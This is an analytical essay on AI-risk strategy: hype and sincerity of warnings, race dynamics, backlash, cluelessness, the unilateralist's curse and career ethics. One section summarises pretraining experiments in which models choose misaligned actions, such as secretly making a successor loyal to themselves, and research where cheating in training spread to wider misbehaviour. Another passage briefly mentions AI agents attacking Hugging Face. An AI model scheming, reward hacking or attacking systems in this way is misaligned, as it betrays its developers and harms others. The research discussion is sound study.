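Some critics think that AI companies talk about catastrophe to sell AI. A chief executive who says that a model might destroy the world also implies that it is the most powerful product ever made, and investors may notice only the second claim. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and newspapers covered the fairly weak text generator heavily. Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, reached a reported valuation of $32 billion within a year without a product. Its name, which implies that superintelligence could be unsafe, didn't deter investors, though they may simply have been betting on Sutskever.

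The same statement can warn people about AI and interest investors in it. The July 2026 letter by employees of AI companies, which Clark reprints on his website, warns that progress could become hard to control. It also says that the world's leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", which both a safety official and an investor would want to know.

Hype is a poor explanation for why the warnings exist. Yudkowsky was giving them long before there was anything to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Nvidia has made more money from AI than any developer, yet its chief executive plays down the dangers. If the warnings are meant to win over the public, they have failed, since most Americans want AI to slow down.

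Tallinn describes a more believable commercial motive, which is hiring. Many of the best researchers know that AI could get out of control, so they have more respect for leaders who admit it. He guesses that Mark Zuckerberg had to pay billions for talent partly because Meta dismissed the risk, though Meta was also trying to catch up quickly. He believes many leaders are sincere but says outsiders should be somewhat unsure about any particular one.

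The companies that talk most about the risk have also accepted commercial costs: Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are imperfect evidence of sincerity, because announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is better evidence, because a company seeking attention would have announced it at the time.

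Asking for regulation is weaker evidence that a warning is sincere. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that Amodei wants heavier regulation and fewer decisions left to the heads of technology companies, himself included. He gives up nothing until a legislature acts, and the details of the law may suit his company. Still, a sincere warning can attract investors as effectively as a cynical one. Warnings plausibly increase investment, but their effect is hard to separate from that of models that people can see working.

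### Warnings as reasons to win

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that superintelligence would soon follow and give its owner a decisive military advantage. He concluded that the United States and its allies must build it before China. He took the danger of losing control seriously, and wanted a large lead partly to leave time for safety work. By 2025 he was running an investment fund named after the essay, with more than $1.5 billion.

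Official language soon resembled that of Aschenbrenner's essay. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. American officials were already competing with China over chips, and AI companies had their own reasons to encourage a race, so this doesn't prove that Aschenbrenner persuaded anyone.

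*AI 2027* is a better test, because it was meant to warn people about a race. It describes how competition between American and Chinese developers could lead to superintelligence and, in one of its two endings, human extinction. According to Rodriguez's introduction to an interview with its lead author, more than a million people read it within weeks, including Vice President JD Vance. In May 2025 Vance told the New York Times that he had read it and worried about some of the same things. Asked whether the United States could pause, he answered that China might not, and that Americans could end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. But he had already told a summit in Paris that February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. So the scenario didn't make him want to race, but it didn't dissuade him either.

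A reasonable person can read such a warning and carry on. Suppose an official values an American success at 1, a Chinese success at 0.3 and a disaster at 0, and assumes that America will win if it races and that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. If the risk of disaster is 20% whoever builds it, racing is worth 0.8 and standing aside 0.24. If a warning convinces the official that the risk is 60%, those values fall to 0.4 and 0.12, but racing is still better because China's system would be just as dangerous. An agreement under which neither country builds superintelligence might be worth 0.5 to the same official. That is less than the value of racing when the risk is 20%, but more when the risk is 60%. So a frightening warning makes an agreement more attractive, but only to officials who believe that one is possible.

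Warnings about China's intentions make officials less likely to believe that China would coordinate on AI. Tallinn complains that people dismiss this possibility too quickly, since Chinese officials have said they are open to coordination, though he admits he can't tell what they really intend. The talks that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 are some evidence for his view. An agreement between governments would also have to restrain the companies. Hassabis has described AI as arriving amid "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, with geopolitical rivalry on top, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

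The usual historical comparison is the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy, first asked his colleagues to keep their results secret, but a French team published anyway. Szilard then helped write the letter, which warned that Germany might build an atomic bomb and urged the government to support American research. Germany never came close to building one, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail.

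Einstein's letter to Roosevelt had less effect than people often suppose. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee with an initial $6,000, and the American effort became serious only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Their report might well have had the same effect without the letter.

The parallel also fails in more important ways. Szilard wanted to speed up American research, so the letter worked as he intended. Most people who warn about AI want to slow it down, and Aschenbrenner's essay resembles the letter much more than the calls for a pause do. Szilard also wrote privately to one government, whereas the Chinese government can read a public warning about AI the day it comes out. Finally, an atomic bomb can't act on its own against the country that built it, but a government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone, including its owners,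 would see much less point in winning a race to build it. Warnings are most likely to start a race if they convince officials that AI is powerful but not that it is hard to control.

Szilard thought the world was headed for grief, but Tallinn takes some comfort in how hard people then worked to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, and in the world's survival so far.

### Political backlash

Peter Thiel once funded Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a private lecture in September 2025, according to recordings described by Gizmodo, Thiel said the Antichrist of the 21st century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", referring to the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Most critics use less religious language. The White House's AI adviser, for example, has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators.

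Political spending has followed these complaints. In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state-level AI rules and wants a light national standard. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That was less than a sixth of what Leading the Future said it had raised.

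Backlash against warnings speeds up AI development if it prevents rules that would have slowed it down. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which is the kind of result the industry had wanted. New York passed the RAISE Act anyway, and California had already passed a law on frontier AI that September.

Warnings about extinction caused only part of this. State legislators have also proposed rules on deepfakes, children's use of chatbots and discrimination in hiring, and companies would spend money to fight expensive rules whatever their purpose. An industry also has no reason to spend $125 million on defeating a movement that achieves nothing, so the spending is partly a sign that the warnings had begun to produce laws, and it doesn't prove that campaigners should have kept quiet. Amodei's complaint is more specifically about sensational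 warnings. If their tone created opponents that a calmer case would not have, the tone hurt the campaigners without helping them get a law. It is hard to say how many opponents a calmer case would have avoided, since Amodei's own company tried to be calm and the White House attacked it anyway.

### Warnings as training data

Tallinn avoids giving a probability of doom partly because he fears self-fulfilling prophecies. This could happen literally with language models, because they learn from web text that includes fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI that deceives its makers. A model that has learned to associate AI with such behavior might behave that way when a developer tells it that it is an AI. This would make AI more dangerous without making it arrive sooner.

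Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Each model learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and only the text about AI differed. The first model got ordinary web text. The second got web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with stories about evil machines. The other two got ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents described AI systems misbehaving, while the other's described AI systems facing the same temptations and behaving well.

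The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first column below, but none covered those in the second, which tested whether the effect spread to new questions.

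| What the model learned from | Misaligned choices, scenarios the documents covered | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI improved the model's choices, so what people write about AI seems to matter. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including novels and films, so the 14-point drop in the first column overstates the effect that warnings alone could have had.

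The third row is the more direct test of warnings, and the effect is small. The researchers wrote an average of 2,780 documents for each scenario in which an AI does the wrong thing, yet misaligned choices rose by only six percentage points, and on new scenarios they didn't rise at all. Picking at random would produce the misaligned action half the time, so a rate of 51% is no evidence that the model had come to prefer it. One more essay about dangerous AI would presumably make no detectable difference among the billions of pages a developer collects.

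Chatbots go through further training before anyone uses them. After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, the one first trained on text about misaligned AI surprisingly made fewer misaligned choices than the one first trained on ordinary text. They suggest that a model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, the warnings might even help. The benefit of the positive documents also lasted through this training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model first trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model first trained on ordinary text.

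These models were far weaker than the best current ones, and larger models may react differently. Choosing between two written answers also isn't the same as acting, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises related research at Anthropic, which found that a model that had learned to cheat in training also misbehaved in other ways. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it carried out tasks. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers gave the model documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad. The paper also reports Evan Hubinger's worry that the problem could get much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman, because people have written so little that is good about superhuman AI.

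Developers can deal with much of this themselves. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding positive documents near the end of the first stage of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, and it lowered average scores on tests of ability by only about two percentage points. This remedy has much smaller drawbacks than asking people to stop writing about the danger, and it would also counter the influence of existing novels and films, which nobody can take back.

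## Acting when the sign of one's effect is unknown

A grant-maker considering a fellowship, or an engineer with an offer from a frontier developer, has to decide before everyone agrees on how companies, launches and warnings affect existential risk. Some try to estimate the effect of each option in *microdooms*, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 expected lives among the eight billion people alive. A donor who could otherwise save a life for about $5,000 through a global health charity should then be willing to pay up to $40 million to avert one microdoom.

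### Estimates in microdooms

The table shows how much one safety researcher achieves on a few simple assumptions.

| Assumptions | Microdooms averted by one person |
|---|---|
| 100,000 researchers would cut the risk by 20 percentage points, each doubling of the workforce helps equally, and there are 350 researchers now | 50 |
| The same, but there are 10,000 researchers now | 1.7 |
| Growing from 350 researchers to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 points, and everyone contributes equally | 10 |
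| 350 researchers already cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 286 on average, about 25 for the median researcher |

The answers differ by a factor of more than 100, but none can be negative because every row assumes that safety researchers only lower the risk. Someone can use a model like this to compare two jobs that both reduce risk, but not to find out whether a job reduces risk.

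Cost-effectiveness models of training programmes have the same weakness. Suppose a fellowship costs $1 million and trains 50 people, 40 of whom would have become safety researchers anyway. The fellowship adds ten researchers, and if each averts 10 microdooms over a career, it averts 100 at $10,000 each. An evaluator can measure the number of extra researchers but has to assume how many microdooms each one averts.

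The calculation also leaves out graduates who speed up AI. Based on McAleese's figures, each year of acceleration adds an estimated 0.9 percentage points of risk, or about 25 microdooms per day. If the fellowship's graduates bring advanced AI forward by one day in total, the programme still averts about 75 microdooms, but if they bring it forward by five days, the programme adds about 23 microdooms on balance. A difference of four days, which nobody can measure, therefore turns an excellent programme into a harmful one. Christiano guessed that his own early work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, so one very productive graduate could determine whether the programme raises or lowers risk.

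Rough estimates also need a correction for how surprising they are. Suppose most projects of some kind have effects scattered evenly around zero, typically about 10 microdooms in either direction. A model predicts that a new project will avert 50 microdooms, with a typical error of 50. If the projects' effects and the model's errors both follow bell curves, combining the prediction with what is typical for such projects gives a best estimate of about 2 microdooms averted. There is a 42% chance that the project does harm, even though the model's prediction alone makes it look clearly good.

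### What a company scorecard measures

Grading a company's behavior is easier than estimating its effect on the risk. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts assessed nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling very advanced systems. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ in existential safety.

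The institute wants to make safety practices easy to compare, and so put reputational pressure on companies that might otherwise put profit first. If companies respond by improving, the scorecard itself lowers the risk. But the grades are an imperfect measure even of conduct. The institute can't check what companies report about themselves, and four of the nine didn't answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The overall grade is a plain average of the six areas, so existential safety counts no more than an area that includes user privacy and watermarks. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence also stops on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's first place for risk assessment doesn't take into account its agents'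 attack on Hugging Face about five weeks later.

Even perfect grades wouldn't show a company's net effect. In the earlier break-even calculation, good conduct is evidence only of how much safer the company's system would be than a rival's, not of the company's chance of winning or how much its presence makes others hurry. DeepSeek got an F, but it had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose which companies to grade. A careless company that stays behind the frontier may add less risk than a C+ company that sets the pace.

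The grades are more useful for choices that only move business from one company to another. If a customer will spend the same amount on AI either way, switching to a better-behaved developer adds little to the total pressure to build it. A good grade is much less useful to somebody deciding whether to found another AI company, which could add to that pressure.

### Arguments that reverse the answer

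Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's net effect is good or bad. It is a worse problem than not knowing how large a benefit will be. A donor who thinks a project will save between ten and a thousand lives can fund it expecting to do good, but can't if it might either save a thousand or kill a thousand. Even a project that is more likely to help than to harm can still raise expected risk. One with a 60% chance of averting 10 microdooms and a 40% chance of adding 30 adds 6 on average.

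Nick Bostrom calls an argument a *crucial consideration* if it would change the direction of a plan rather than just its details. The debate about AI contains many. RLHF looks good because it makes models easier to control, but bad because it also makes them easier to sell. The overhang argument makes it look good again, and the chip factories funded by the AI boom make it look bad again. The doomed climber argument of Cappelen and colleagues is also a crucial consideration, and it challenges safety measures in general.

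Anyone who stops after the latest of these arguments assumes that there isn't another one. Suppose each undiscovered argument has a 30% chance of reversing the verdict, independently of the others. With one left to find, today's verdict has a 70% chance of being right. With two, the chance is 58%, because the second may undo a reversal by the first, and with three it is 53%. Most arguments aren't crucial, though. If each has only a 5% chance of reversing the verdict, today's verdict has about an 86% chance of being right with three left to find.

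### When ignorance cancels out and when it doesn't

Unknown consequences are a problem for every decision. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly delays them both, and then other people whose paths they cross. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few seconds almost certainly means a different child. Everything that child and its descendants do then counts among the consequences of helping the old lady.

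An act's effects on who gets born spread to more people with each generation, so its remote effects don't die away as some philosophers have hoped. Greaves argues that random good and bad effects don't cancel out either, though others have hoped they would. If an act has 10,000 remote effects, each as large as the benefit of helping the old lady and equally likely to be good or bad, their net effect will typically be about 80 times as large as that benefit. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will turn out for the best.

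People still have a reason to help the old lady cross the road. Greaves distinguishes an act's actual outcome from its expected value, which depends on what the person can know beforehand. Helping her might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and there's no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities cancel exactly in expectation, though they won't in fact. That leaves the foreseeable benefit of getting her across the road.

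The philosopher James Lenman objects that this reasoning depends on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to tell apart. The principle can give contradictory answers. Suppose all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The chance that it is red is one half if the options are red and not red, but one quarter if they are red, blue, green and any other colour. Greaves accepts that an unrestricted principle fails but thinks it is much less troublesome than Lenman supposes. In the case of the old lady, the two possibilities are mirror images, so the way to divide them is obvious.

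Greaves calls such cases *simple* and thinks they are harmless. *Complex* cluelessness arises when people have particular reasons to expect large effects in each direction and can't tell which reasons are stronger. Those reasons aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out. Almost every decision in the dispute about AI is of this kind. An engineer who joins Anthropic can ignore the chance of delaying a stranger's commute and so changing who is born in 2040, but can't ignore the chance of speeding up AI. There is a definite mechanism for that harm and a different one for the benefit of having careful people at the frontier, and no reason to expect the harm and the benefit to be equal.

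Being unsure which of two options is better is different from thinking they are equally good. If they are equally good, an extra $100 for one of them should settle the choice. But $100 won't settle it for someone who can't decide whether working at a frontier developer helps or endangers humanity. That person may be unable to give a single probability that the job does good, only a range such as 35% to 65%, and the job looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other.

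*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. If so, people may not be entitled to ignore the remote effects of helping the old lady either. That would matter a great deal for ethics but make little difference to the engineer, whose case is already complex on Greaves's view.

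An engineer who refuses a job or a campaigner who keeps quiet also has an effect of unknown sign, so doing nothing isn't a safe default. Caution still gives people a reason to prefer choices they can reverse, such as delaying a publication by six months.

### The unilateralist's curse

Uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms is more dangerous when any one of several actors can take it alone. Suppose ten research groups have each discovered the same training method, and publishing it would do harm. Every group wants what is best for humanity, but each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. With 30 groups, it is about 96%.

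*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when altruistic people each follow their own judgement in such cases, somebody acts more often than is best for everyone. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that auctions have a similar problem. The highest bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Likewise, the group that publishes is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

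A group that notices it is alone should therefore become less confident. Suppose that each group approves good ideas 90% of the time and harmful ones 10% of the time, and that half of all ideas are good. An idea your group approves then has a 90% chance of being good. If you learn that two other groups considered it independently and both rejected it, the chance falls to 10%. Inaction by other groups is weaker evidence than rejection, because they may never have thought of the idea or may have lacked the money to try it.

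As a remedy, Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which people give some weight to what the others think before acting alone. If the ten groups published only when at least six approved, they would release the harmful method about once in 7,000 cases. But voting also stops good ideas that most people misjudge. If publication would be good but each group had only a 10% chance of seeing this, somebody would publish 65% of the time when the groups acted alone, but only about once in 7,000 cases under the voting rule. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes this objection, and reports that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. Many valuable warnings and discoveries came from people whom a majority would have stopped.

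The 65% also depends on the groups making independent mistakes. AI researchers read the same arguments, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all ten groups always reached the same conclusion, the chance that somebody publishes would be only 10%, but a vote would give no protection.

The curse describes some AI actions better than others. It fits publishing a method or releasing a model for anyone to download, because a single group can do either and nobody can undo it. It fits founding a company less well, since each new company adds some pressure and the founders can in principle stop. A pause is the opposite case because every developer has to agree, so the least worried one decides whether it happens. If ten developers each independently had a 90% chance of deciding to stop, all ten would stop only 35% of the time.

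### Reasoning that suits the reasoner

The curse arises even among people with perfect motives. AI developers also offer high pay, prestige and influence, so people who judge their own effect on the risk often gain from a favourable answer.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo argues that people deceive themselves especially easily when they estimate their marginal effect, because they can imagine many ways the future might go and the past might have gone without them. Someone who wants to take a job can focus on the scenarios in which taking it helps. Ngo thinks this is what went wrong in the history of alignment research he describes, and he includes himself, since prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

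People in the field sometimes admit to the same bias. In the forum discussion *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on an enormous scale), one writer says that people with careers in AI safety, including the writer, probably have a motive to believe it does good.

Ngo compares arguments about marginal effects to attempts to time a stock-market bubble. Investors should be very sceptical of an adviser who says the market is in a bubble but offers to invest their money while prices rise and sell before they crash. The adviser's success depends on what other investors do, many of whom have the same plan, and every purchase makes the bubble bigger. A developer that plans to race until AI becomes dangerous and then stop has a similar problem. Its position is worse in one way, because selling in time protects an investor from the crash, but stopping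 in time does not protect a developer from a catastrophe that a rival causes.

Ngo proposes some rules that don't depend on such estimates. The main one is to choose as if you were deciding for many more people than yourself, because others may copy you or reason in the same way, and an honest choice helps to set a norm. He adds that underestimating your influence is worse than overestimating it, because if you underestimate it, your choice matters more than you thought. Someone who followed this rule would be less likely to join a harmful organisation to limit the damage, or to justify racing by saying that they are the good guys.

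The rule can change the answer. Suppose each of 100 worried engineers would add 1 microdoom by speeding up a company's work. The first to join would avert 2 by influencing colleagues, but later ones would have less influence, and all 100 together would avert only 50. An engineer who considers only his or her own choice sees a net benefit of 1 microdoom, but if all 100 reason this way, they add a net 50. In the discussion of Ngo's essay, Anthropic's Sam Marks similarly says that his company already has many capabilities staff who care about safety, so one more has little influence.

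An accurate marginal estimate would also show this if each engineer knew how many had already joined. The rule helps most when people decide at the same time or don't know what the others are doing. Its weakness is that the person using it has to decide which group they are choosing for. If every engineer in the world refused to build more powerful AI, the danger would largely disappear, but if only the worried ones refused, the work would go on without them. Ngo admits that his rule is blunt, particularly for people in unusual positions, but advises them to apply it too often rather than too rarely.

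For more complicated decisions, Ngo wants people to publish the beliefs their decision depends on, and later to acknowledge when events prove those beliefs wrong or say openly that they have changed their minds. An engineer might write that she is joining a company because she expects it to stay behind the frontier. If it then takes the lead, her friends can ask why she is still there. Ngo thinks that if Amodei had publicly discussed an intention not to advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded much better when Anthropic began advancing them. He prefers statements by individuals, because nobody in particular has to answer for a group's statement.

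Finally, Ngo thinks that people who want to improve the world must sometimes give up money, prestige or power. His examples include MIRI, which kept its research private by default because it feared advancing AI capabilities. He gives Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving only modest credit for leaving AI companies to work in government, because they swapped one kind of power for another. He also warns against treating generosity as proof of integrity. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave heavily to charity but also committed an enormous fraud. Ngo puts more trust in people who criticise the powerful when few others will.

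### Restraint that nobody sees

Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, thinks Ngo underestimates how hard it is to live by these rules. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models were bad at acting as agents and how to improve them, such as by giving them space to write down their thoughts. The ideas looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group didn't publish them and worked on other things. Kulveit says people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. If his group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members rich or famous. Instead it had trouble keeping staff and finding money, though its funding improved in 2026.

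Kulveit's other example is Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, whom Ngo praises for standing up to OpenAI. Kokotajlo drew wide attention partly because he had worked there. Someone with even better judgement might never have joined, and so would not now be cited as a model of integrity. Ngo's readers also listen to him partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

One commenter suggested that researchers publish a hash of a dangerous idea, a short code that hides the idea but can later prove that they had it. Another had considered this and decided it was too much work, since showing that an idea was any good would require writing it up and perhaps testing it. Having an idea is also only a small part of making it work.

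Ngo answers that communities that give credit for restraint will achieve more of their goals in the long run, and that they can stay small and exclude people who can't bear the sacrifice. Kulveit doubts that most people can sustain this restraint. In his experience, their beliefs shift until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, so they rarely decide to endanger everyone for money. Clever people just find better justifications. He would rather change the incentives than rely on sacrifice. His approach seems right for a field of thousands, while Ngo's might work for a few dozen people who know one another. The two approaches can also support each other if funders who trust Ngo's rules pay people to follow them.

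### Can anyone avoid estimating the effect?

Marks accepts part of Ngo's case against him. He agrees that he follows much the same policy as Christiano did, and says that if the policy made things worse, he should abandon it rather than argue that this time will be different. But he thinks the case then depends entirely on whether the policy did make things worse, and he wants the harm weighed carefully against the good. He would welcome an argument that avoided this complicated question but doesn't see one. He also points out that the effects of acting are easier to observe than the effects of not acting, so people looking back at a career tend to overrate action. Kulveit makes the same complaint, and it applies to Marks's own favourable view of past safety research.

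Marks also doubts that researchers would avoid self-deception by pursuing Ngo's alternative, research aimed at deep scientific understanding, because people who judge their work by argument alone can persuade themselves that they are making progress. He argues that practical applications are a good test of whether an insight is real, and that researchers who refuse to ask questions that might advance capabilities will do worse science. Ngo replies that he doesn't want to forbid any questions, but objects to a field in which researchers mostly ask whether a method works and seldom try to explain what they observe.

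Ngo compares the present with the years before the First World War, when every government could give sensible reasons for arming. Marks answers that the comparison fits people who want a favourite company to win, but that others are more like medics, or like engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help their army fight. Ngo likes the engineer comparison but thinks it supports his side. He argues that if hundreds of people who want to prevent a war take jobs improving weapons, outsiders can no longer tell who is sincere, who is rationalising and who is lying, and their movement loses its ability to oppose the war.

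In the same discussion, Ngo goes further and proposes a norm of treating any appeal to a counterfactual that nobody can check as a rationalisation, unless the person making it has shown great integrity, for example by being willing to expose an employer's bad behaviour. One critic preferred a community in which people honestly try to estimate their effects, and inevitably rationalise somewhat, to one whose norms exclude too many good plans. Another argued that if people deceive themselves, they should instead rely more on standard methods that others know how to check, such as economic analysis of marginal effects.

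### Rules of thumb or calculation

A rule's advantage over case-by-case judgement depends on how biased the judges are and how bad the mistakes would be. In a hypothetical set of 100 possible projects, half would each avert 10 microdooms and the other half would do harm. An unbiased judge approves 70% of the good projects and 30% of the bad ones. A judge who gains from going ahead approves 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. The table gives the total microdooms averted.

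| Who decides | If each bad project adds 10 microdooms | If each bad project adds 20 microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids all the projects | 0 | 0 |
| An unbiased judge | 200 | 50 |
| A judge who gains from going ahead | 50 | −350 |
| The same judge, if an independent and unbiased reviewer must also agree | 195 | 75 |

Even the biased judge does better than a ban if mistakes are no worse than successes are good. If mistakes are twice as bad, the biased judge does great harm and a ban is much better. Adding a reviewer does better than a ban in both cases, but only if the reviewer is independent. A colleague with shares in the same company, or a friend who has read the same blogs for ten years, will tend to make the same mistakes.

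Marks, who works for an AI developer, gives practical advice along these lines. He warns that staff at AI companies may play up favourable evidence when they give career advice, and suggests also talking to thoughtful people who don't work at one. He thinks accelerating a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way for anyone to improve the world, and recommends independent evaluators and government institutes instead. Because this advice goes against his employer's interest, it is better evidence than a recommendation to work there would be.

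Rules of thumb also require some calculation. A rule against ever working at a frontier developer would have kept out both Kokotajlo and the people who built ChatGPT, and somebody has to judge whether losing both would have been better. Conjecture's demand for an overwhelming case is a strong presumption rather than a ban, like most people's presumption against theft. Such a presumption makes most sense where mistakes are permanent and the person deciding stands to gain, as when a company considers releasing a powerful model that anyone can download and modify. It makes less sense for a six-month research grant that the funder can decline to renew.

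A calculation is still useful when plausible changes to its inputs don't change the sign of the result. The fellowship in the earlier example averts 100 microdooms before counting acceleration, but it becomes harmful if its graduates bring advanced AI forward by more than about four days. If a grant-maker can't say whether the true figure is one day or ten, the estimate can't justify the grant. If the fellowship instead trained auditors for governments, and even a pessimist put the acceleration at a few hours, the grant-maker could be fairly confident that it reduced risk, although the size of the reduction would still be a guess. The grant-maker could also change the programme to reduce the acceleration, for instance by paying graduates to work outside the companies for their first two years.
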